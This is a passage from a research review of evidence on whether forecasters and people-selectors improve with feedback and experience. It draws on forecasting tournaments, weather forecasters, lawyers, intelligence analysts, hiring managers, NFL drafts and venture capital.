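Chang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that practice helps, based partly on a measure they call targeted practice, the average number of forecasts a person made per question. Trained people made more forecasts per question than untrained people, for example 1.58 compared with 1.35 in year 1, and 4.27 compared with 1.90 in year 3. People who made more forecasts per question also tended to be more accurate. A statistical analysis linked roughly a fifth of the benefit of training to these extra forecasts in years 1 and 3. They write in the discussion that this link appeared in three of the four years, but their results show it in only two.

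Making more forecasts per question can improve a score without any learning. Suppose two people give an event a 60% chance on the first day of a question that stays open for 100 days. After 50 days, news reports make the event look almost certain. One person raises the forecast to 95%, and the other never looks at the question again. When the event happens, the person who updated scores about 0.16 and the other scores 0.32. Their initial judgments were equally good, so the scores differ only because one person updated after the news.

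Frequent updating may also reflect interest or free time. It is still useful, since an employer would want forecasts that account for the latest news. But to show that practice improves judgement, researchers would need to find that people who had already seen many outcomes made better first forecasts on new questions.

Mellers and colleagues found that training improved accuracy in both years, as did working in a team, even after they adjusted for how many forecasts people made per question and when they made the first one. The effect of the course therefore does not depend only on updating.

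Scores can also improve during a year without forecasters learning anything. Chang and colleagues calculated the average score for each day of the tournament, as if all open questions had been settled that day. Both groups' scores improved over the year, which the researchers took as evidence that practice helps. But questions usually get easier as their deadlines approach, because more information is available and there is less time for surprises. Scores would therefore improve if more of the open questions were close to their deadlines late in the year.

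Mellers and colleagues report scores for different stages of a question, which show how large this effect can be. The table gives the average scores in year 2 for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Superforecasters were the most accurate forecasters of year 1, whom the project had put in special teams.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
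| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among people working alone, training improved scores by 0.02 to 0.04, while untrained people scored 0.20 better in the last week of a question than in the first. Even a modest change in the mix of new and old questions could therefore look like a large gain from practice. Researchers could avoid this problem by using only first-week forecasts, comparing those on questions that opened early in the year with those on questions that opened late, and checking both against newcomers' forecasts on the same questions.

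### Confidence was close to accuracy from the start

Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over the first three years. They compared the probability each person gave to the answer they thought most likely with how often such answers were right. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 2 percentage points. The paper's summary gives the figure as 3 points.

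| | Confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Working alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training reduced overconfidence mainly by lowering people's confidence, as in many of the laboratory experiments. Unlike the training in some of those experiments, it did not make people underconfident on average. Teams became better calibrated because their members were right more often, even though they were slightly more confident than people working alone.

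The largest errors came from forecasts made with complete certainty. People assigned a probability of 100% in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of these came true. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts were especially unreliable soon after a question opened.

Even untrained people working alone were much less overconfident than the participants in earlier research, whose confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 9 points on average. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular scores helped, but there is little support for this in their data. In the first month of year 1, average confidence was 59.0% and accuracy was 57.0%, so calibration was already good. Most forecasters had probably seen few results by the end of that month, because the project did not publish scores until ten questions had closed, and questions stayed open for almost four months on average.

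The paper's results section reports that calibration improved from the beginning of a tournament year to the end, but its discussion of limitations reports no evidence of improvement. In the last month of year 3, confidence was 76.4% and accuracy 76.1%, a smaller gap than at the start, but the questions and many of the forecasters had changed by then.

Other features of the tournament may explain the good calibration. The participants were volunteers, almost all with university degrees, and they knew that the project would score them. They also had to give a probability for every possible answer, which earlier research had found to reduce inflated probabilities. All the groups shared these features, so the experiment cannot show which of these features mattered.

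### How superforecasters were found

Mellers and colleagues report that people in teams were more accurate than people working alone in both years. In year 1, a third group worked alone but could see the range of other people's forecasts, and its accuracy was between that of the other two groups. Team members shared news articles and criticised one another's reasons. They had also received extra advice on how to work together, so the benefit came from the combination of teamwork and advice.

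After year 1, the project took the five most accurate forecasters from each of its twelve experimental conditions. It called these 60 people (about 2% of the total) superforecasters and put them in five elite teams of 12. In year 2 they did far better than every other group. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

More frequent updating probably explains only part of superforecasters' lead. In the first week of a question, when forecasters had little time to update, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other groups 0.38 or worse. But these weekly averages do not appear to adjust for forecasters choosing their own questions, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

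Mellers and colleagues found no evidence that the superforecasters had regressed to the mean, as they would have if their first-year success had been luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* likewise reports that they defied the expected regression two years in a row. But AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says that there was some regression, and that roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) takes the same figure from *Superforecasting*, co-written by Philip Tetlock, a leader of the project, and gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in successive years.

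These reports can all be right if working in elite teams offset some of the luck that top forecasters lost in the second year. With a correlation of 0.65, the top group's lead over the average forecaster should shrink by about a third in the second year. If scores follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. A figure of 70% suggests that the elite teams and the extra effort helped people stay near the top, or that the rule for keeping the title was less strict than finishing in the top 2%.

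The project put all its top forecasters in elite teams, so nobody knows how they would have done in ordinary ones. If it had randomly left half of them where they were, that half's scores in year 2 would have shown how much of the elite teams' lead came from picking the right people. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* concludes that the top forecasters were "partly discovered and partly created", but the project's design doesn't show how large each part was.

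### Past accuracy as a predictor

Accuracy also persisted among people who never joined an elite team. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted 15 of them on average. Over the other 174 questions, the two groups stayed 0.54 apart on the difficulty-adjusted scale, so the worst forecasters did not catch up with the best despite receiving regular scores.

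Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Its forecasters were volunteers in 2018 and paid workers from an online job site in 2019. The researchers used three scoring methods to compare each person's accuracy on the first and second halves of the questions.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 | 547 |
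| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average questions answered per person | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between the two halves | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.4 means that someone who was one standard deviation better than average in the first half would be only 0.4 standard deviations better in the second, on average. The paid workers in 2019 answered about four times as many questions, and a standard formula for the effect of test length predicts that this alone would raise a correlation of 0.36 to about 0.69. Their higher correlations therefore don't show that their skill was more stable.

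Himmelstein and colleagues then asked how soon a record becomes useful. In both years, after only 20 questions had closed, how people had forecast so far predicted their later accuracy better than tests of reasoning and knowledge did. In 2018, the number of forecasts someone had made was the best predictor at first, and past accuracy overtook it only after about 40 questions had closed. Among the paid workers, who all had to make at least five forecasts a session, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

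In a further check on the 2018 data, the researchers used early questions to predict who would do best on 64 later ones. Test results alone correlated at 0.22 with later accuracy, while past performance correlated at between 0.28 and 0.41, depending on the scoring method. Simple averages gave the 0.28, and methods that adjusted for when people made their forecasts gave the higher figures. Without that adjustment, someone who always waits until the last week can look more skilled than someone who forecasts early.

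A record of 20 questions can help choose among many forecasters, although telling consistently good ones apart takes about 100, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. Self-assessment is a poor substitute for a record, since Moore and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate.

### Choosing better forecasters or improving them

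An organisation can get better forecasts by training its forecasters or by relying more on the good ones. In the second case, the forecasts may improve every year even if no individual forecaster does.

In the Good Judgment Project, differences between people were larger than the effect of the course. The best and worst groups differed by 0.54, so choosing the best 100 forecasters instead of average ones might have gained about half of that. The course gained between 0.07 and 0.15 on the same scale, but it was cheap, and an organisation can train everyone without waiting for outcomes.

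Organisations can benefit from selection without dismissing weaker forecasters. In the 2018 tournament, Himmelstein and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts but gave more weight to people with better past performance. This lowered the group's score from 0.271 to between 0.238 and 0.251, depending on how they measured accuracy. Atanasov (2023) cites newer research suggesting that the skill of a group's members may matter more than the method of collecting or combining their forecasts.

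Grant makers can't be selected by past accuracy until the results of their grants are known. The training course may be more useful because it teaches people to look up how often similar cases succeeded, but the tournaments tested it on forecasts of political and economic events, not on choosing people.

The tournaments also leave open which parts of the course work. A newer training study could help answer that, but its results do not seem to be public yet. In November 2025, Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Training Survey*, asked people to predict how much different training modules would improve forecasting accuracy, and offered prizes by lottery for good predictions. If the modules have different effects, forecasters could spend their hour of training on the ones that help most.

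## Professions that learn their results and professions that do not

Tournaments last a few years at most, but some people make predictions throughout their careers. If people learn from results, those who see theirs quickly and clearly should judge better than those who don't, and veterans should judge better than beginners. The usual examples are weather forecasters, who are well calibrated, and lawyers and doctors, who often aren't.

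### Rain forecasts and bridge contracts

In 1965 the US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme of giving the public a probability of rain (Murphy and Winkler, 1984, *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology*). A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain today knows the result by tomorrow. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from earlier trials and routine forecasts that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably, which in meteorology means with good calibration.

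In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous plots the rain forecasts from the 1984 paper beside physicians' diagnoses of pneumonia from a 1981 study. The weather forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated. Most of the physicians' points lie below the line of perfect calibration, because their patients had pneumonia less often than the physicians estimated.

Weather forecasters also collect results quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and says 90% on a tenth of those days. After a year, the forecaster has about 36 results for the 90% forecasts, enough to notice if only 70% come true. A lawyer who finishes ten cases a year and is 90% sure of the outcome of one of them each year would need 36 years to collect as many.

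Bridge players learn their results even sooner. Before play begins, one pair commits to winning a certain number of tricks, and a few minutes later everyone at the table knows whether it succeeded. When Gideon Keren studied players' estimates of their chances in 1987, experts were almost perfectly calibrated and amateurs were overconfident. Plous notes that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters all receive regular feedback. But amateurs also see the result of every hand, so quick results cannot fully explain the difference. The experts may have played many more hands, or become experts partly because they were good at judging chances.

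### Lawyers who misremember what they predicted

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the chance of doing at least that well. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases. The lawyers' average estimate was 64%, but only 57% of them reached their goal.

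The overconfidence came from lawyers who had put their chance of success above 65%. The 65 lawyers who put it at 45% or less were too pessimistic. Their estimates averaged 27%, but they succeeded 48% of the time. Experience made no clear difference.

| Years of practice | Lawyers | Average confidence | Reached their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 220 | 65% | 57% |
| More than 10 | 231 | 63% | 55% |

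Both groups were overconfident by about eight points. But with groups this size, chance could shift the difference between their success rates by up to nine points either way, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit of experience. Each lawyer predicted only one case, so the figures describe the calibration of groups, not of individuals.

Lawyers eventually learn how their cases end. But when researchers asked them afterwards whether they had met their minimum goal, without reminding them what it was, 66% said yes, while a comparison of the outcomes with the original goals showed that 57% had. Of the 208 lawyers who fell short, two-thirds were somewhat or very pleased with the result. A lawyer who expects to meet the goal 64% of the time and remembers meeting it 66% of the time won't notice any overconfidence. Delay alone would not cause this mistake, and a written note of the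 goal would prevent it.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also asked 212 of the lawyers to think of reasons they might fail, and then to give a probability. Average confidence was 64.3% with or without this exercise. The calibration course that Kelly and Mandel studied includes a similar exercise but combines it with repeated tests and feedback.

An earlier Dutch study of criminal lawyers, by Marijke Malsch, also found no benefit from years in practice, but lawyers who handled more cases a year in one field were better calibrated. Lawyers may therefore learn more from many similar cases than from a long career of varied ones, although they may also specialise in the kind of case they already judge well.

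### Clinicians and the patients who get better

In 2009 Paul Spengler and colleagues combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians who made judgements about mental health and other psychological questions. Clinicians with more training or practice were more accurate, but only by about 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time.

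Doctors often get results that are hard to interpret. Mandel and Barnes (2014) point out in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that a doctor has little reason to question a diagnosis if the patient recovers. But the patient might have recovered anyway, or the treatment might have worked on an illness other than the one diagnosed. The pneumonia figures may also reflect doctors' caution, not only their knowledge. A doctor who thinks missing a case is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray may state a high probability to justify the X-ray.

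### Intelligence analysts who did well without scores

Intelligence organisations seldom score their analysts' forecasts, so the analysts should be poorly calibrated if good calibration requires regular scoring. Mandel and Barnes tested this with 1,514 forecasts from reports that 15 Canadian analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability, such as a one-in-ten chance that a country would start a war within six months. Experts outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened.

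The Brier score was 0.074, which is the uncertainty (0.240) minus the discrimination (0.182) plus the calibration error (0.016). The forecasts therefore accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. The analysts were underconfident by almost eight points, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident.

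The final sample left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their wording was too vague to say whether they had come true. It also excluded forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might" instead of numbers. The Brier score was still good when it was recalculated to include these forecasts. It rose to 0.090 when unclear outcomes were counted as partly right or unknown, and to 0.097 when forecasts without numbers were treated as 50%.

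Mandel and Barnes found that senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling apart events that would happen and events that wouldn't. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the chance that the first had received the higher forecast was 95% for senior analysts and 91% for junior ones, where guessing would give 50%. An article in Policy Options took this as a sign that experience improves accuracy. But the statistical test treated the forecasts as independent, although only 15 people made them, so one or two unusually good senior analysts could have produced much of the difference. Experience had no significant effect on underconfidence.

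Managers reviewed each of these analysts' forecasts, colleagues often commented on them, and the analysts had to defend them to sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this pressure made the analysts careful, which would explain why they were most underconfident about difficult and important questions. Criticism before the outcome is known may partly replace scoring afterwards, but it may also make people too cautious.

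A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", which the researchers turned into numbers. These forecasts were also well calibrated overall but underconfident. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and again found high accuracy and underconfidence. They recommend that agencies track the accuracy of their forecasts, which most still do not do.

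Readers may benefit from such a record even if the analysts don't learn from it. Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme with a fixed rule that, for example, changed 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They had chosen the rule to suit these forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. Turning 90% into certainty is also risky when a single surprise could do great harm.

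### What else differs between occupations

People often explain the good calibration of weather forecasters by their quick feedback, but occupations differ in many other ways.

| Occupation | When results arrive | Can the forecaster affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | Usually within a day or so | No |
| Bridge player | Within minutes | Yes, by playing well or badly |
| Lawyer | After months or years | Yes |
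| Physician | Sometimes soon, sometimes never | Treatment can change the patient's recovery |
| Intelligence analyst | Mostly within a year, usually without scoring | Not directly |

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers are overconfident partly because they can influence their cases and badly want to win. Both are also true of bridge players, yet the experts among them were well calibrated. So influence and the desire to win don't always lead to overconfidence, though they may make it harder to correct when results come slowly.

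People in the same profession who get much the same feedback can differ in how accurately they judge their chances. In civil cases, lawyers for plaintiffs and lawyers for defendants both gave themselves a 65% chance, on average, of reaching their goals. Defendants' lawyers reached them in 63% of cases, but plaintiffs' lawyers in only 52%. Both sides learn the result at the same time, so the speed of feedback can't explain why plaintiffs' lawyers were much more overconfident. The two sides may set different kinds of goals, or plaintiffs' lawyers may need more optimism to take on a case.

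Weather forecasters can also start from the National Weather Service's statistical probability forecasts, whereas lawyers have no similar number to start from. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, ran three experiments at four forecast offices, including one on how such guidance affects forecasters' rain probabilities. If the guidance is already well calibrated, a forecaster who changes it only slightly will be well calibrated too, even without learning from past results.

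Question difficulty is another problem. In *Judging political judgment*, a reply to the study of Canadian analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out that 96% of the analysts' forecasts were for less than a year ahead, while many of Tetlock's experts had looked five years ahead or more. More than half of the analysts' forecasts had an almost perfect score, which suggests that many questions were easy.

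Experts had rated some questions as harder, but only after the events, when outcomes can seem more predictable than they were. The follow-up study offers some evidence against this objection, because the reports' most prominent judgements were as accurate as the rest, though prominent questions are not necessarily hard. Tetlock and Mellers also report that their best tournament teams had Brier scores similar to the analysts' over similar periods. The teams received regular scores and the analysts did not, but the two groups answered different questions, so their similar accuracy doesn't show that scoring is useless.

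Comparing beginners with veterans can also mislead because some people leave the profession. Suppose half the beginners are overconfident by 20 points and half are well calibrated, with no overconfidence. If half of the overconfident ones leave within ten years, average overconfidence falls from 10 points to about 7, although nobody has learned anything. Giving veterans the hardest cases has the opposite effect and can hide real learning. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues think this may have happened with the lawyers they studied. A study that follows the same people, and keeps track of those who leave, avoids the distortion from departures but still has to allow for changes in their cases.

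### Has any profession improved after receiving scores?

Weather forecasting provides the most direct evidence. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) compared the first and second years of an experiment with weather forecasts for Zierikzee, a Dutch town. *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Önkal and Muradoglu, 1995) reports that this study and another from 1985 found that calibration feedback helped working forecasters. Because the forecasts were part of a real job, this is better evidence about a profession than a quiz. But unless some forecasters go without feedback, a comparison of two years has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after study.

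Önkal and Muradoglu did compare randomly assigned groups, though their 68 participants were business students. Each week for four weeks, the students forecast the price change of each of 34 shares on the Istanbul stock exchange by dividing 100% among six ranges. One group then saw only the new prices. A second group also saw the price changes beside its own forecasts. A third group saw all of this plus its overall score and calibration figures. The table shows each group's median result. The overall score is the sum of the squared gaps for all six ranges, and lower is better in every column.

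| | Overall score, week 1 | Overall score, week 4 | Calibration error, week 1 | Calibration error, week 2 | Calibration error, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.035 |
| Price changes beside forecasts | 0.914 | 0.891 | 0.088 | 0.373 | 0.030 |
| Performance feedback | 0.887 | 0.818 | 0.078 | 0.365 | 0.029 |
| Equal chance for every range | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.057 |

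The last row describes an imaginary forecaster who gives every range the same probability every week and so never learns. This forecaster's calibration error still fell by 0.022 between the first and last weeks, because the market changed. The error of the group that saw only prices fell by only slightly more, 0.026, which is weak evidence of learning. Performance feedback looks more useful. The students who received it reduced their calibration error by 0.049, and they were the only group whose median score in week 4 was better than the imaginary forecaster's.

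In week 2, calibration error rose to at least four times its previous level in all three groups. If the researchers had started measuring then, each kind of feedback would have seemed to produce a large improvement by week 4. A profession that starts keeping score after an unusually bad year could easily make the same mistake. The experiment lasted only four weeks, and the performance feedback group also heard an explanation of the scoring measures beforehand, which could account for some of its advantage.

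A stronger test would introduce scoring in a randomly chosen half of a profession's offices and in the other half a year later. Both groups would record probabilities from the start. The researchers would compare forecasts on similar questions and include people who left in the analysis. A weather service could do this within a couple of years. Law firms could too, but they would need many lawyers because each finishes few cases.

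Intelligence agencies get unplanned feedback when the public criticises them for missing an attack or raising a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers warn that the easiest response is to avoid repeating the last mistake. An agency that missed an attack can issue more warnings, which will catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. This makes its analysts quicker to warn but no better at telling real threats from harmless events. Records of many forecasts, including those for periods when nothing happened, would show whether both kinds of error had fallen.

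## Selectors of people and the later performance of those they chose

In the 1950s Daniel Kahneman, then a young psychologist doing national service, helped the Israeli army choose soldiers for officer training. In one test on an obstacle field, eight strangers with a long log all had to get over a wall. If anyone touched the wall, or the log touched the wall or the ground, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who lost their temper and who gave up, then graded each soldier's ability to lead.

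Every few months the selectors compared their grades with the opinions of the commanders at the officer-training school. As Kahneman recalls in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011), the selectors' forecasts were better than blind guesses, "but not by much". The selectors were disappointed for a while. Then another group arrived, lifted the log, and seemed to show just as clearly who would make a good officer. The poor results did not change how the selectors judged new candidates, and barely reduced their confidence. Kahneman later called this the illusion of validity.

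In some laboratory experiments, one summary of past results was enough to reduce overconfidence. The army selectors could also have become better calibrated by calling fewer soldiers stars or failures. They didn't, Kahneman thinks, because each soldier they watched on the field made such a clear impression that a general fact about their past errors seemed irrelevant. The feedback did little to improve their discrimination, since they learned that their grades predicted poorly but not which signs would have predicted better.

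Kahneman wrote this account decades later and gives no figures for accuracy. The forecasts may also have looked worse than they were, because the commanders saw only the soldiers whom the selectors had let through.

Kahneman later redesigned the army's interviews with recruits. Interviewers had relied heavily on intuition, according to the bank UBS. Under the new procedure, they had to ignore their general impression and ask detailed questions on set topics. The questions were about civilian life, according to Kahneman's Nobel autobiography, as quoted in albertcory50's *My intellectual heroes part 3*. The interviewers rated six traits, and only then closed their eyes and wrote down an overall judgement. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman reports that the six ratings together predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the closed-eyes judgement did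 about as well. The interviewers were given this method by a psychologist and did not discover it by studying their own results.

### No skill, equal skill and no improvement

Poor results can support three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The story of the log and the wall is not enough to show that nobody can pick people well.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
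|---|---|
| Selectors have no skill | Their ratings predict later performance better than guessing would |
| Selectors do not differ in skill | Some selectors keep getting better results than others with the same choices |
| Selectors do not improve | The same selectors become more accurate with experience, on similar applicants |

If ten grant makers all had a validity of 0.3 throughout their careers, they would have some skill, but they would be equally skilled and would not improve. A foundation would choose worse grants if it replaced them with a lottery, but it would have no reason to work out which of the ten to keep.

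### Do selectors have any skill?

Some selectors' judgments clearly do predict later performance. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health had funded after panels of scientists scored the proposals. Scores one standard deviation worse were associated with about 15% fewer citations, even after adjustment for the researchers' earlier publications, grants and institutions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) cites this as evidence that human reviewers can see something in a proposal that isn't captured by a CV and other quantitative measures.

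The grants study is limited evidence about a single grant maker. A panel combines several people's opinions, which cancels some of their errors, so the average reviewer may be much less accurate than the panel. Citations are also an indirect measure of a project's success, and nobody could count them for projects that weren't funded.

Hoffman and colleagues studied managers whose judgement seems to have made some choices worse. Fifteen firms introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to call-centre work or data entry. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could follow or ignore the rating. Turnover was a serious problem, since half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it.

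The researchers then compared 445 managers by how often they made exceptions, which meant hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. When a manager's rate was one standard deviation above average, the people they hired left about 6% sooner, even compared with those hired by managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

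To test whether managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, Hoffman and colleagues compared the people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants who were passed over that month but hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate was too uncertain to mean much. The managers also do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays to get faster workers. At the six firms that supplied figures for output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

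These results don't rule out skill among the managers. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who overruled the test often with managers who did so less often, and no firm in the study hired by the test alone. A manager could still be good at choosing among green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been hired only after a green applicant declined. But the pattern held when they looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every job. They add that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks, which would fit the results for grant reviewers.

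### Do some selectors choose better than others?

*Individual Differences in Interviewer Ratings* (Pulakos, Schmitt and colleagues, 1996) examined how well the ratings of 62 interviewers, who had each interviewed about 25 people, predicted job performance. Luck in which people each interviewer saw (sampling error) could account for all the variation in accuracy between interviewers.

When each interviewer is judged on only 25 people, luck has a large effect. The standard deviation of an observed correlation is roughly (1 − *r*²)/√(*n* − 1), where *r* is the true correlation and *n* the number of people. For a true validity of 0.3, that gives 0.91 ÷ 4.9, or about 0.19. Among interviewers who all had exactly this validity, 95% would have observed values between −0.06 and 0.66. An employer comparing the highest and lowest values would see one interviewer who seemed brilliant and another who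 seemed useless.

The interviewers' true validities could still have differed slightly. If they had a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly all of them would lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and the best interviewers would be about twice as accurate as the worst. Yet a study of this size would still attribute all the variation to luck more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling an interviewer with a validity of 0.2 from one with 0.4, an employer would need later results for about 325 people interviewed by each.

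Interviewers differ in how they judge. *The Employee Selection Interview* (Graves and Karren, 1996) describes 29 recruiters filling the same customer service job at one company. The recruiters used five criteria, such as work experience and communication skills, in 13 different ways. One recommended 6% of applicants and another 56%. The least effective recruiters, as judged by hiring supervisors, were those who contradicted their own ranking of the criteria when they rated applicants. But the supervisors may have preferred recruiters who thought like them.

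Graves and Karren also cite a 1986 study by Dougherty and colleagues in which interviewers' validities ranged from 0.02 to 0.26. This apparent difference between no skill and some skill may be due to chance, because even for two interviewers picked in advance, a gap that size would be statistically significant only if each had rated about 130 people. Recruiters who use very different criteria can also be equally accurate, if each criterion carries some information about the job.

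A more practical test is whether the same selectors do well year after year. Kahneman applied it to 25 wealth advisers at a firm that based their bonuses largely on each year's results. The correlations between their rankings in different years averaged 0.01. Advisers pick investments rather than people, but researchers have also applied the test to sports teams.

Every year the teams of the National Football League (NFL), the top league of American football, take turns choosing college players in a draft. Massey (2011), in *Flipping Coins in the War Room*, counted how many games each player started in the first five years and compared this with the average for players chosen at the same point in other drafts. This adjusts for the fact that the worst teams choose first and get the most promising players. In the drafts from 1991 to 2006, how well a team's picks did in one year did not predict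 how well its picks did in the next (the correlation was −0.14, not significantly different from zero).

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Wharton professor studies NFL draft, NFL folly*, Massey says that choosing players takes skill but that the teams are equally skilled. He puts the share of team differences due to chance at "between 95 and 100 percent". Players chosen early perform better on average than players chosen late. A team that picked names at random would therefore do much worse than its rivals, but a team with slightly better scouts would be hard to identify.

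The difference between 95% luck and 100% luck also matters over a long period. If lasting differences in skill accounted for 5% of the variance in one year's results, they would account for about 34% of the variance in ten-year averages, because the luck would partly cancel out. That assumes each team keeps its skill for ten years, but managers and scouts move between teams, so a few people could be consistently good at drafting even if no team is.

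A team also decides who plays, so a weak team may start its new players more often than a strong team would. Massey found similar results with other measures, including selection for the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game. This reduces the concern, but a team's coaching and injuries also affect those measures.

Massey and the economist Richard Thaler also argued that teams give up too much for the earliest picks, since players chosen later in the first round give more value for their salaries. Another objection, made by Brill and Wyner (2024) in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, is that a team may sensibly give up more for a chance at a rare star who could win it a championship. In 2013 the Miami Dolphins traded the 12th and 42nd picks for the 3rd. Measured by value for money, they gave up more than twice as much as they got, but their expected number of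 elite players rose by 40%.

Brill and Wyner discuss the trade value of picks and do not test the claim that chance explains the differences between teams. But a team that looks for stars could have a poor draft record when measured by the number of games its picks start.

### Venture capital: better judgement or better choices?

Venture capital firms, which judge founders as part of choosing young companies to invest in, have more persistent results than NFL teams. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) studied American investments made from 1961 to 2008, which numbered 46,013 according to the business school IESE (2019). About 20% of the companies later sold shares to the public, which is usually the most profitable result. Each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments predicted that the share going public among all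 its later investments would be about 1.6 percentage points higher.

Some investors may keep doing well through skill, by recognising good companies or helping them more after investing. Nanda and colleagues cite work by Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, who found large and lasting differences in performance even between partners in the same firms. But a partner can also keep doing well because of the region and industry they work in, or because good companies come to them.

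Nanda and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. Roughly half of the persistence disappeared when they compared investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of company growth. They also found that a firm's early success was predicted by how well other firms had done in the places and years in which it made its first investments. Early success that came from such conditions persisted as strongly as early success in general, which is hard to explain if the lasting advantage comes from an ability to pick particular companies.

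When firms with early successes moved into industries and regions that were new to them, they chose no better than firms without early successes, which counts against the explanation that they have a talent for spotting promising industries. They did, however, begin to join larger groups of investors and to invest at later stages, when there was less doubt about a company's prospects. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the remaining persistence.

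Nanda and colleagues conclude that early success, even if lucky, gives a firm access to better investments. Founders and other investors want to work with a firm that has a good record, so it can choose from a stronger group. A grant maker could have the same advantage if one famous grantee led the best young researchers to apply. The later successes of those researchers would then make the grant maker seem a better judge of applicants than it was.

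The evidence for access is strong but leaves some room for skill. If founders are right that certain investors give better advice, those investors will attract better companies because of their skill, and adjusting for access will remove part of the effect of skill. A direct test would have several firms rate the same companies before anyone knew which firms could invest, so that better access could not help any of them.

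An investor choosing between venture capital firms may not care whether a good record comes from judgement or access, provided it continues, but it is hard to tell which firms' records will. *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) covers both venture capital and funds that buy established companies. It estimates that firms in the top quarter have expected returns, after fees, 7 to 8 percentage points a year higher than firms in the bottom quarter. But luck affects venture capital funds so much that an investor would need to see 25 or more of a firm's past funds to identify it as top-quarter with reasonable certainty. A firm that started a new fund every three years would need about 75 years to produce that record.

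Some of the apparent persistence comes from overlap between a firm's funds rather than from lasting differences between firms. A firm often starts a new fund before the old one has finished, so both go through the same good or bad market. Korteweg and Sørensen attribute 44% of the correlation between a firm's funds to this overlap.

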